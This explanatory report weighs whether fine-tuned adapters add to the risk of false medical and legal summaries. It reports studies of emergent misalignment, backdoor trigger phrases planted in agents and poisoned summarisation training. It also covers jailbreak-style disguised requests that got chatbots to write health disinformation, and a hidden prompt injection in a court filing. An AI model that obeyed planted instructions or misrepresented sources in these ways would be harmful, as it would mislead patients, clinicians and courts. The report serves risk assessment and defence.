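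The researchers confined the harmful behaviour to medicine by adding a training penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the general misbehaviour came back. The broadly harmful version also fitted the medical training examples better than the narrow one, with a smaller change to the weights.

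It may seem odd that a model gets better at giving bad medical advice by becoming bad at everything. One possible reason is the way training punishes mistakes. The loss for an answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the training answer, so a rare confident mistake can outweigh many small gains. Suppose one model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. Another behaves badly only when it recognises a medical question. It gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 in 98 cases out of 100, but only 0.01 in the two cases that it takes for something else, such as a question about compensation after an operation. Their average losses are:

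- always harmful: −ln(0.9) = 0.105
- harmful only in medicine: [98 × −ln(0.95) + 2 × −ln(0.01)] / 100 = 0.142

The selective model does better on 98% of the questions but has a higher loss, so training favours the other model. These figures are invented, and the explanation is still a hypothesis.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment is far from universal after training on insecure code. They trained LoRA adapters for 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, twice per model with different random starting points, and compared the results with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. Another three models did so in one run.

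Training on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect and made all 12 models misaligned. This difference is partly due to the test, which required models to complete 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including human safety, harm and deception. A model that has learned to be careless about patients' safety may do badly on such prompts without changing much in other ways.

Truthfulness is a better test of how far the harm spread. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, seven of the 12 models got worse after the medical training. The other five learned to give reckless medical advice without a clear loss of truthfulness elsewhere.

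Larger models became more misaligned after medical training, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Chua and colleagues (2025), who trained two versions of Qwen3 on bad medical data. The version with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and the one with eight billion did so between 0% and 9% of the time. General misbehaviour may thus be less likely to reveal harmful training in a small model that fits on a gaming computer. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues observed the effect in much smaller models, so size isn't a reliable guide.

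The length of training matters as well. In the code experiments, the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early could prevent misalignment. With medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task on average, and no model could learn 90% of it without becoming misaligned. The models became less truthful later. In four of the six cases examined, stopping early prevented this while preserving at least 90% of the model's skill at giving bad advice.

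Schreiber and Goldstein see a legitimate use for this in testing medical students, since a model could generate realistic wrong advice and still grade the students' answers truthfully. The same separation would also help someone who wants a model to be reliable on every subject except one.

### Lying about one subject only

Emergent misalignment is mostly irrelevant to direct misuse. A person who uses an adapter to write false summaries of vaccine trials doesn't have to ask it about anything else, so they won't care if it would give terrible financial advice. The effect becomes a problem for them only if it changes the summaries, for example by making them sarcastic or absurd.

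Someone who passes a tampered model to a clinic has more reason to worry about general misbehaviour. If a nurse asks the model to draft an email and it recommends fraud, the clinic will probably stop using it. Such misbehaviour can therefore act as an accidental warning sign, but an unreliable one, because some models don't show it and a penalty added during training can prevent it.

A model can also lose the warning sign of general misalignment while keeping the original fault. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then gave it a small amount of further training on correct examples. Further training on either secure code or good health advice removed nearly all of the general misalignment, but the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A model that behaves well in conversation may therefore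 still be unsafe for the task its users care about.

Changes are easier to keep narrow when they don't involve a trait as broad as harmfulness. Li and colleagues trained three small models on datasets in which 1% of the examples linked a topic to an unusual kind of answer. The models produced a changed tone or a planted line of code in 64% to 72% of answers about the chosen topic, and in at most 1.5% of answers about comparable topics. The change of tone may have spread so little because it didn't activate the kind of malicious character that Wang and colleagues describe.

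The researchers had much less control over how the models changed. They wanted the models to become more negative about a politician, but the models became more positive. Anyone trying to slant summaries against a drug or a defendant would need better control.

Li and colleagues also trained AI agents to perform a malicious action when they saw a secret phrase. When half of the training examples were malicious, all five models performed the action every time they saw the phrase, but four of them also performed it at least 70% of the time without the phrase. With fewer malicious examples, the models performed the action less often without the phrase, but three of them then responded to the phrase no more than 20% of the time. Cheap LoRA adapters had been enough for the medical recommendations, but they could not plant this behaviour effectively in models this small, so the team trained all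 the weights instead.

Yang and colleagues don't report whether their harmful medical models also misbehaved on unrelated questions. The near-normal exam scores don't rule this out, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still give malicious advice in conversation.

### False legal content

There is much less evidence about law, and the most direct comes from the OpenAI study. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 legal questions with wrong answers, and it became about as misaligned as the models trained on other kinds of wrong advice. They also included law in a reinforcement learning experiment, in which a model tries different answers and receives a score for each. A grading program rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and in many of the subjects the model became misaligned without being given any examples of bad advice. Chua and colleagues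 also found emergent misalignment after training on legal data, according to Schreiber and Goldstein.

Wang and colleagues tested the model's general behaviour with 44 questions in eight categories, including health, dangerous activities and power-seeking, but not law. The study shows that training on false legal advice can damage a model's general behaviour, but not how often the model's legal statements would be wrong or whether a tenant or a lawyer would find them believable.

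The medical study by Yang and colleagues measured how often a model reached a specific false conclusion on new documents. There seems to be no equivalent study in law, although researchers could check whether a summary names the right winner or cites a real case at least as easily as they can check a vaccine recommendation.

### Models trained to write false summaries

Two studies trained models on false summaries of news articles. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) altered 10% of the training examples in the MultiNews collection so that the summaries contradicted the articles. In the example it presents, the trained model's summary of a new article reversed the article's meaning throughout.

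*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a similar experiment, again with 10% of the MultiNews training data. One article reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in central Turkey. Before the harmful training, the model's summary gave a death toll of at least 47. Afterwards, the summary was still fluent but described a minor earthquake that had brought "positive developments", with victims "enjoying outdoor camping experiences".

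These experiments come closer to the Munich warning than any of the medical or legal ones, because the model had a source document and misrepresented it. They show that a model trained on false reference summaries can learn to write false summaries of articles outside its training data, even when only a small minority of its training examples are false.

The earthquake summary is hardly convincing, however. Anyone who had heard of the disaster would see that something was wrong, and even someone who hadn't would be suspicious of a summary that describes earthquake victims as cheerful. The training reversed the tone and meaning of the whole text, whereas a useful deception would change one important point and leave the rest intact.

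No published experiment appears to have trained a model to write false summaries of judgments, statutes, trial reports or patient notes, so the Munich warning's central prediction is untested. A direct test would have to measure how often the intended falsehood appears in summaries of new documents, how accurate the rest of each summary is, and whether readers with legal or medical training notice the falsehood.

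A model trained to insert a false claim could have difficulty keeping the rest of its summary accurate. Even with honest adaptation, about one in five of Mistral 7B's Supreme Court summaries contained a factual error. A deceptive adapter for a similar model would probably produce such errors alongside the intended one, and a reader who noticed a garbled case name might start to doubt everything else.

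## What fine-tuning adds to prompting, and whether readers believe the result

An adapter trained to write false summaries of drug trials might not make much difference, because whoever trained it could instead prompt an ordinary chatbot or write the summaries by hand. The adapter matters only if its summaries are cheaper to produce, harder to trace or more convincing than summaries made in those other ways.

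### Marginal risk

An adapter's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what prompting alone makes possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this idea to open-weight models, but it also works for adapters. If a propagandist can already publish 1,000 false summaries a month by prompting, and an adapter raises the number to 1,200, the added harm comes from the extra 200 summaries and any increase in how convincing the other 1,000 are.

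The paper sets out six steps for assessing a claim about misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier analyses and found six incomplete. One of the six, on disinformation, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably much larger. The Munich warning meets little of this standard, since it does not identify who would misuse adapters or compare adapters with other methods.

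Fine-tuning sometimes adds a lot. The paper's clearest example is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Fine-tuning lets an open image model depict a specific person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill can use it. It is harder to show that fine-tuning adds much for text, because an unaltered language model can already write about any drug or court.

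The right baseline for judging fine-tuning also depends on how the misinformation arises. For direct misuse, it is a prompted model. Someone who wants to deceive a clinic with a tampered model could instead hide instructions in a chatbot or in the documents it reads, so that is the baseline for tampering. For honest error, the baseline is the unadapted model, which also makes mistakes. The Munich team's best-scoring medical adapter produced about 17 more unsupported claims per 1,000 than the unadapted model did.

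### What instructions alone can do

The most direct comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who also tried to get harmful medical recommendations without training, by adding a harmful instruction that a user would not see. The table gives the results for the same 200 test patients. "Extra effect of training" is how many percentage points further harmful training moved the result in the harmful direction than the instruction did. A negative number means that the instruction had the larger effect.

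| Model | Vaccine recommended after instruction | Extra effect of training | Dangerous drugs recommended after instruction | Extra effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | −13.9 | 61.2% | −1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 4.0% | +1.5 | 80.6% | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5% | −10.4 | 86.0% | +8.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | −2.0 | 82.6% | −2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | −2.0 | 65.2% | +14.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | −1.5 | 96.5% | −5.5 |
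| Vicuna 13B | 1.5% | 0.0 | 86.6% | −1.5 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 11.9% | +9.4 | 11.4% | +62.7 |

The instruction had a larger effect than training in ten of the 16 comparisons, and training had a larger effect in five, though many of the gaps are small enough to be chance. The team made the harmful training examples by prompting a model to write bad answers, then trained other models to give similar answers without the prompt. An adapter trained this way roughly reproduces the instruction's effect, so it has little room to exceed it.

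PMC-LLaMA is the exception, because training worked on it where prompting mostly failed. Its makers had already adapted it to medical text, and it was poor at following instructions of any kind. GPT-4 was also hard to steer when prompted to discourage vaccination. The prompt suited patients who were still in hospital, and it had limited success with published case reports, which often describe how the patient recovered. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting may be less universally effective than training. That is fair, although someone who notices a prompt failing can rewrite it in a few minutes.

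In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of falsehoods. They instructed five models to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so eight times out of 20.

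These tests went through the interfaces that software developers use. In November 2025 much of the same team tried the public websites and apps, with 30 direct requests for disinformation and 60 that disguised the request with a character or a fictional story. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, report these results:

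| Service | Direct requests that produced disinformation (of 30) | Disguised requests that produced disinformation (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

ChatGPT had improved since a similar test in 2023, but Copilot had become worse at refusing direct requests. The two services used closely related models, so the difference may come partly from the controls around those models. A refusal from one service does little to stop someone who can use another.

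Open-weight models can be just as compliant. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly all the medical disinformation the researchers requested, with supporting references. The most resistant system in the study, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, still produced it in 35 of 50 cases.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would write a false summary of a particular document. Many of the claims were familiar myths, which are easier to write than a report of a real trial with one result changed. The best evidence about prompting for summaries is the Swiss study of court decisions, where a sentence or two about the writer's role was enough to produce recognisably one-sided accounts. There is no comparable result for fine-tuning in law or medicine so far.

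### Instructions hidden in a document

A deceiver can also put the instruction in the source document, without changing the model or its prompt. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, describes a case from a Connecticut court in July 2026. A man representing himself in a lawsuit against a weight-loss surgery company filed a motion containing white text in three-point type. The text would look like blank space to a person, but software that extracted it would find an instruction to agree with his filing and help reverse a decision by the court's chief clerk.

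SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that a man lost the right to file electronically after hiding a prompt injection in a court document. It was believed to be the first documented attempt of this kind against an American court. Someone at the court noticed that the document had more white space than his earlier ones. The man described what he did as an audit of the court's systems. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., wrote that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and compared the hidden text to secretly contacting a juror during a trial.

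The attempt could not have worked because the court does not use AI to process filings, but other courts are starting to use summarising tools. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes a Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, who had warned a year earlier that invisible instructions could bias an AI summary of a brief. When lawyers tested the idea, some models flagged the hidden text and others did not. A Brazilian labour court fined lawyers who tried the trick earlier in 2026.

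Hidden text is much easier to produce than a tampered adapter, and it can affect a model the deceiver has no access to. But it works only in documents the deceiver writes or can alter. A litigant can plant an instruction in his own motion but not in a Supreme Court judgment or someone else's trial report. A tampered adapter could distort the summary of any document the victim gives the model, including documents that did not exist when the adapter was trained. It also leaves no hidden text for a clerk to find.

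### What training can still add

Style is the most obvious advantage of an adapter, though prompting is catching up. In *Domain Adapted Text Summarization with Self-Generated Guidelines*, Michail, Rudnikowicz and colleagues (2025) used three requests to have a model compare its own summaries with two reference summaries and write guidelines for making its summaries more like them. On lawsuits, scientific papers and patents, automatic scores with the guidelines matched or beat those for a plain request and for a prompt containing examples. These comparisons are between prompts, so they do not show that guidelines work as well as an adapter. Still, the law students who read Supreme Court summaries preferred GPT-4 Turbo, which had no special training for the task, to the adapted Mistral.

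An adapter may reduce the cost of each summary, depending on what it replaces. Including two typical cases from the Munich legal test set in the prompt as worked examples, with their reference summaries, adds around 10,400 tokens and more than triples the input for each new case. Guidelines of 300 tokens would add only 7%. The larger saving comes from using a small model instead of a large one, which may matter to someone producing thousands of summaries but not to someone who wants a single misleading account of a vaccine trial.

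A person can download an unaltered open-weight model and prompt it at home, where no company sees the requests. Using an adapter adds no privacy, though privacy is often part of the case against adapters.

A more important difference is that fine-tuning leaves no visible instruction. A harmful prompt is ordinary text, and anyone who can see it will understand its purpose. A dishonest supplier can hide the prompt by offering a finished chatbot, as in the scenario that Yang and colleagues tested, and its users would be no better protected than users of a tampered adapter. But if a hospital runs the model on its own computers, its staff can inspect every word that enters the model, though they can't read an instruction that exists only as numbers in the weights.

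People can share adapters as files, as they can prompts, though prompts are far smaller. Clinics might download an adapter labelled as a medical summariser, but few would download a prompt that tells a model to conceal side effects. The risk that fine-tuning adds to prompting is therefore clearer for tampering than for direct misuse, since a propagandist who writes the summaries personally has no one to hide the instruction from.

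Stronger open-weight models further weaken the case for adaptation. PMC-LLaMA needed training because it could not follow instructions well, but Llama 3.3 70B followed harmful instructions at least as readily as most of the older models. The open-weight models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than any in these experiments. If they follow harmful instructions as readily, a person with enough hardware to run one would have little reason to train it for direct misuse. An adapter would still be useful for getting similar work from a smaller, cheaper model or for overcoming refusals.

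### Three meanings of "convincing"

A summary can be convincing because it looks professional, because the reader believes it, or because it changes what the reader does. For example, a tenant might think a summary of a housing judgment is well written but doubt its conclusion, or believe the conclusion and still ask a lawyer before acting.

The evidence on professional appearance is mixed. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose between versions of research abstracts. Overall, 45% preferred a human-written abstract that a model had edited, compared with 27% to 28% for abstracts written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. But the preference came from readers who knew how each version had been produced. Readers who had to guess could not reliably tell the versions apart and showed no significant preference. The informed readers seem to have liked the idea of model editing more than any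 improvement they could see in the writing.

In law, a model's style may have more effect. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) describes three experiments in which British adults read short answers to 18 legal problems, some by ChatGPT-4o and some by lawyers. In the first two, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. When they didn't know the source, they gave ChatGPT 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a repeat with new participants, the ratings were 7.08 and 6.82. When the answers were labelled by source, the difference was not significant.

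ChatGPT's answers were shorter but used more complex language, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They did not vary or score the accuracy of the advice, though one example suggests this would be worth doing. A person building a metal fence asked what to do after the council refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the normal height limits needs no permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the property is a listed building or in a protected area. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up the metal fence unnecessarily.

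In the third experiment, participants judged who had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have ranked the pair correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Belief in inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, did take accuracy into account. They collected 150 patients' questions from an online medical service, along with the doctors' replies, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated the AI answers, and the team selected 30 of high accuracy, 30 of low accuracy and 30 doctors' replies. Members of the public saw ten answers each without knowing the source:

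| Average rating | Doctor | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the inaccurate answers about as much as the doctors' replies and were about as willing to follow them. In a separate test, they identified the source correctly only about half the time, and they were just as confident when they were wrong.

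The comparison favored the AI in one respect, because the doctors had typed quick replies on a website, with some muddled sentences and spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand. The "low accuracy" category also included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so some may have been incomplete or debatable rather than false. Participants were imagining themselves as the patient, and a real patient might be more careful or more desperate.

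People trusted an accurate AI answer more when the researchers told them a doctor had written it, but labelling an inaccurate answer the same way had no clear effect on trust.

### Slanted summaries and attitudes

The studies of legal and medical advice show how people react to answers, while *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to summaries. The researchers showed 2,004 people a mock page of search results about one of four disputed health topics. Some people saw an AI summary that emphasised benefits, some saw one that emphasised harms, and a control group saw no summary.

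Readers' attitudes moved towards the summary they read by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical reader of the benefits summary was more favourable than about 60% of those who read no summary and about 70% of those who read the harms summary. This matters for the invented stroke trial because an honest source could support both "halves strokes" and "triples severe bleeding".

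The summaries had weaker effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The harms summary lowered both by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the benefits summary made no clear difference to either. The difference between the two summaries' effects could be due to chance. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, mainly when they emphasised harms. Benefits summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on those who generally trusted AI.

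Xu and colleagues measured what readers believed after reading a summary, and used readers' intentions as a rough guide to their decisions. They did not track what readers did afterwards. Their summaries described a public debate. A summary of a single judgment or trial report might have more influence, because the reader has no competing search results beside it, or less, because the reader is looking for information and has no existing opinion to change.

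### Whether training makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of whether further training makes text more convincing than prompting does. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured how far the conversations moved people's agreement with a statement, on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with a control group.

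The researchers tried two kinds of training on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. It raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, and increased the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points.

The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The Llama model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The eight-billion-weight model went from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

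This result shows that a small open model can become highly persuasive, but it only weakly supports the Munich warning. The warning is about fine-tuning on examples, which made no clear difference. The method that worked did not need to change the small model's weights, and it relied on reactions from tens of thousands of people, which a propagandist with a few dollars and 1,000 false summaries would not have.

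Prompting produced a gain of almost the same size. Models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Accuracy fell here too. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were 62% accurate with this instruction and 78% accurate with the others.

Persuasiveness depended on the number of checkable claims, and it does not seem to have mattered whether they were true. When the researchers told the largest Llama to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Someone slanting a summary might therefore do as well with many true details that favour one side as with an invented one, and would run less risk of being caught.

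These were conversations, and people may react differently to a summary. The experiments also included written messages of 200 words, roughly the length of an abstract. GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a message, which implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points. The same calculation for GPT-4.5 also gives about 7. Readers of a legal or medical summary may be less guarded than readers of a political message, because they probably expect a neutral account rather than an argument, but the experiments did not test this.

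### Whether experts notice

Even professionals don't always check a model's output. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which examines how AI summaries change the framing of their sources, cites earlier work in which experts accepted a model's suggestions without much revision. Shekar and colleagues also asked six physicians to rate answers from AI and from doctors without telling them the source. The physicians saw no significant difference in accuracy, although another panel had placed 44% of the AI answers in the low-accuracy group. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower.

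A small example from emergency medicine comes closer to a real decision. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted it, but the least experienced left it in the note. One error and six physicians are too few to estimate a rate. The example shows an error getting past a doctor's review, but not reaching a real patient's record, because the six were writing notes on the same cases for a comparison.

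The drafts also contained six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those patients without AI, they left out the omitted item 21 out of 36 times. The researchers take this to suggest that the items were not very important. It also means that physicians reviewing the drafts would often have failed to restore them.

Experts can find subtle errors when they have the source in front of them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians assessed summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI. One summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. The real reason in the full record was that the patient was tolerating the lower dose, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening had not yet been done. The false explanation is medically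 plausible, so a reader with only the summary would have had no reason to question it.

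## Checking a summary against its source

The clinicians who spotted the false explanation for a patient's diabetes medication could compare the summary with the full record. Researchers have built software that makes the same kind of comparison for clinical notes, witness testimony and legal citations. These programs are fairly good at detecting statements that the source doesn't support, but much worse at detecting omissions.

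### Checking one claim at a time

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a typical system, which checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's notes:

1. A language model rewrites the summary as short statements, each containing one fact.
2. A search program finds the facts in the notes that are most relevant to each statement, up to a maximum of 50.
3. The language model compares the statement with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.
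4. The program adds up the labels and reports the share of statements with each one.

One summary described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split it into 30 statements and found support for 27, a score of 90%. One of the other three was that doctors had inserted a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the notes, they inserted it for procedures.

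Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label usually counted as correct. For AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the correct label up to 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with each other 85% to 89% of the time. This comparison favours VeriFact, because a majority label is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. Most of the statements were also clearly supported, but when at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time.

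Splitting a summary into separate statements can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and reported that they showed no sign of heart or lung disease or of an infection around the eye. VeriFact turned part of this into the statement that the heart ultrasound had shown no eye infection, though a heart ultrasound can't detect one. It also treats the notes as true, so a mistake in an old note can count as support for the same mistake in the summary.

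But checking by hand is slow. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on their labels, or almost two and a half minutes per judgment. At that pace, the 30-statement summary would take more than an hour to check.

Chung and colleagues used the same Llama model to write summaries and to check them. A hospital worried about tampering would need to check summaries with a different model, because an adapter that distorts the summaries might also distort the verdicts on them.

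### A perfect score without the warning

Like FActScore, VeriFact measures support, the share of a summary's statements that the source backs. Suppose a summary of the invented stroke trial makes 20 correct statements about the patients, the placebo and the fall in strokes, but never mentions that severe bleeding tripled. Its score is 20/20, or 1.0. Adding an accurate statement about the bleeding makes the score 21/21, still 1.0. The misleading summary scores as well as the honest one because the measure ignores omissions.

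A coverage measure starts from the source instead:

coverage = key points included / key points in the source

Suppose the trial report has five key points: the stroke result, the bleeding result, the high-risk patients, the placebo comparison and the two-year period. Leaving out either the bleeding result or the two-year period lowers coverage to 4/5. Because the two results matter more, a checker can give each of them a weight of three and each of the other points a weight of one, for a total of nine.

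| Summary | Support | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all five points | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leaves out the bleeding | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Leaves out the two-year period | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Includes all five points and one invented benefit | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Checking coverage can't replace checking support, because the last summary would get full marks for coverage even if half of its other statements were false.

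Someone also has to decide what counts as a key point, and models are inconsistent about this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two leading models graded the importance of the same medical details, and their agreement was 0.18 out of 1, barely above chance. Another pair of models, given written rules, reached 0.66.

Even a good list of the points a summary must cover doesn't reliably catch slant. The sentence "The drug halved strokes, while severe bleeding rose by one percentage point" would pass a simple coverage check because it mentions both results, but it gives the benefit as a relative change and the harm as an absolute one. To catch this, the list would have to require both results in the same form, such as events per 1,000 patients.

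### Finding omissions in clinical notes

Fox's team, which also ran the audit of AI scribes, tested whether a second model can find omissions when asked to look for problems in a note. The team made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one complete and one flawed note. They removed a fact from 298 of the flawed notes and added or altered one in the other 202. The checking model succeeded if it scored the flawed note lower than the complete one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

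Across eight versions of the check, the models succeeded 79% to 94% of the time with added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% with omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that an added claim gives the model something specific to compare with the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to examine. Rewording the instructions or letting the model vote several times made it flag more or fewer problems, but did not make those flags accurate enough to be useful. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors, so this weakness may be specific to machines.

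It helped to turn the question around. The model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested this both as a series of separate steps and as a single long instruction:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single instruction | 36.9% | 6.2% |

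The single instruction found more omissions and cost about a tenth as much for a single note, but it missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 notes had a similar omission, the single instruction would flag about 37 of them and 56 complete notes. The separate steps would find fewer omissions but name the missing fact, so their alarms would be much quicker to check. Both methods failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere.

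*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies important content with a small model, trained on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have reflected in the summary. For a new patient, the program picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers them. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

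Two clinicians reviewed the program's ten strongest alerts for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 alerts per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system that also used a language model to judge importance. This is impressive for such a cheap check, but more than four in ten alerts were still unhelpful. The review also can't show how many omissions the program missed.

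Because the program learns from past summaries, it probably learns their gaps too. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention a side effect, the program may treat it as unimportant. Human-written notes are also an unreliable standard. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections, and every one differed from its transcript in at least one material way.

### Cheap adapters as checkers

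The technique behind the Munich warning can also train models to check summaries. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, used QLoRA to train three small open-weight models on a single GPU. Their method, MedVAL, teaches a model to compare a medical text with its source and grade the risk from any errors. The training data included texts that another model had written with deliberate errors of varying seriousness. A harmful adapter could be trained with much the same technique and data, but MedVAL teaches the model to recognise false text instead of writing it.

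For comparison, twelve physicians graded 840 AI-written texts from six tasks, three of which were kinds of summarisation. The table shows how well the models separated unsafe texts from safe ones before and after training. OpenAI fine-tuned its own two models.

| Model | Unsafe texts caught: before → after | Safe texts wrongly flagged: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6% → 91.9% | 4.0% → 44.0% |
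| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% → 78.8% | 34.9% → 21.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.8% → 83.9% | 35.7% → 24.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% → 84.8% | 19.3% → 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% → 79.2% | 13.9% → 9.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as the model the Munich team adapted, improved on both measures. The smallest Llama mostly learned to flag texts as unsafe, and would be tiresome to use because it flagged nearly half of the safe ones. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms after training but missed more unsafe texts.

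One test example was a chest X-ray report that described no sign of pneumonia. The AI-written summary called the findings "suggestive of pneumonia". A physician graded the summary as high risk, but a model without the extra training graded it as low risk.

Aali and colleagues used prompts to introduce errors into many of the test texts, so their test resembles intentional deception more than an audit of ordinary mistakes would. But they didn't use an adapter trained to mislead. Missing claims made up only 14.0% of the errors, compared with 45.7% for fabricated claims, so the overall results don't show that these models can find omissions.

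### Legal summaries

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a tool for lawyers who review summaries of depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial. A model extracts key points from the transcript, with their page and line numbers, then marks each one as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. A lawyer can click on a point to see the testimony behind it, compare two summaries side by side or use the list of missing points to improve a summary.

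The tool also checks whether the cited lines support each statement. In one example, a summary referred to a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentioned the $10 million but not life insurance, so the tool marked the citation as insufficient. A lawyer could easily overlook this kind of mistake, because the figure is correct.

The prototype covers nine transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines each. Farzi and colleagues report no trial with lawyers and no error rates, so the design is promising but not yet shown to work. If the model misses an important answer when it extracts the key points, the lawyer won't see that answer on the list of missing points.

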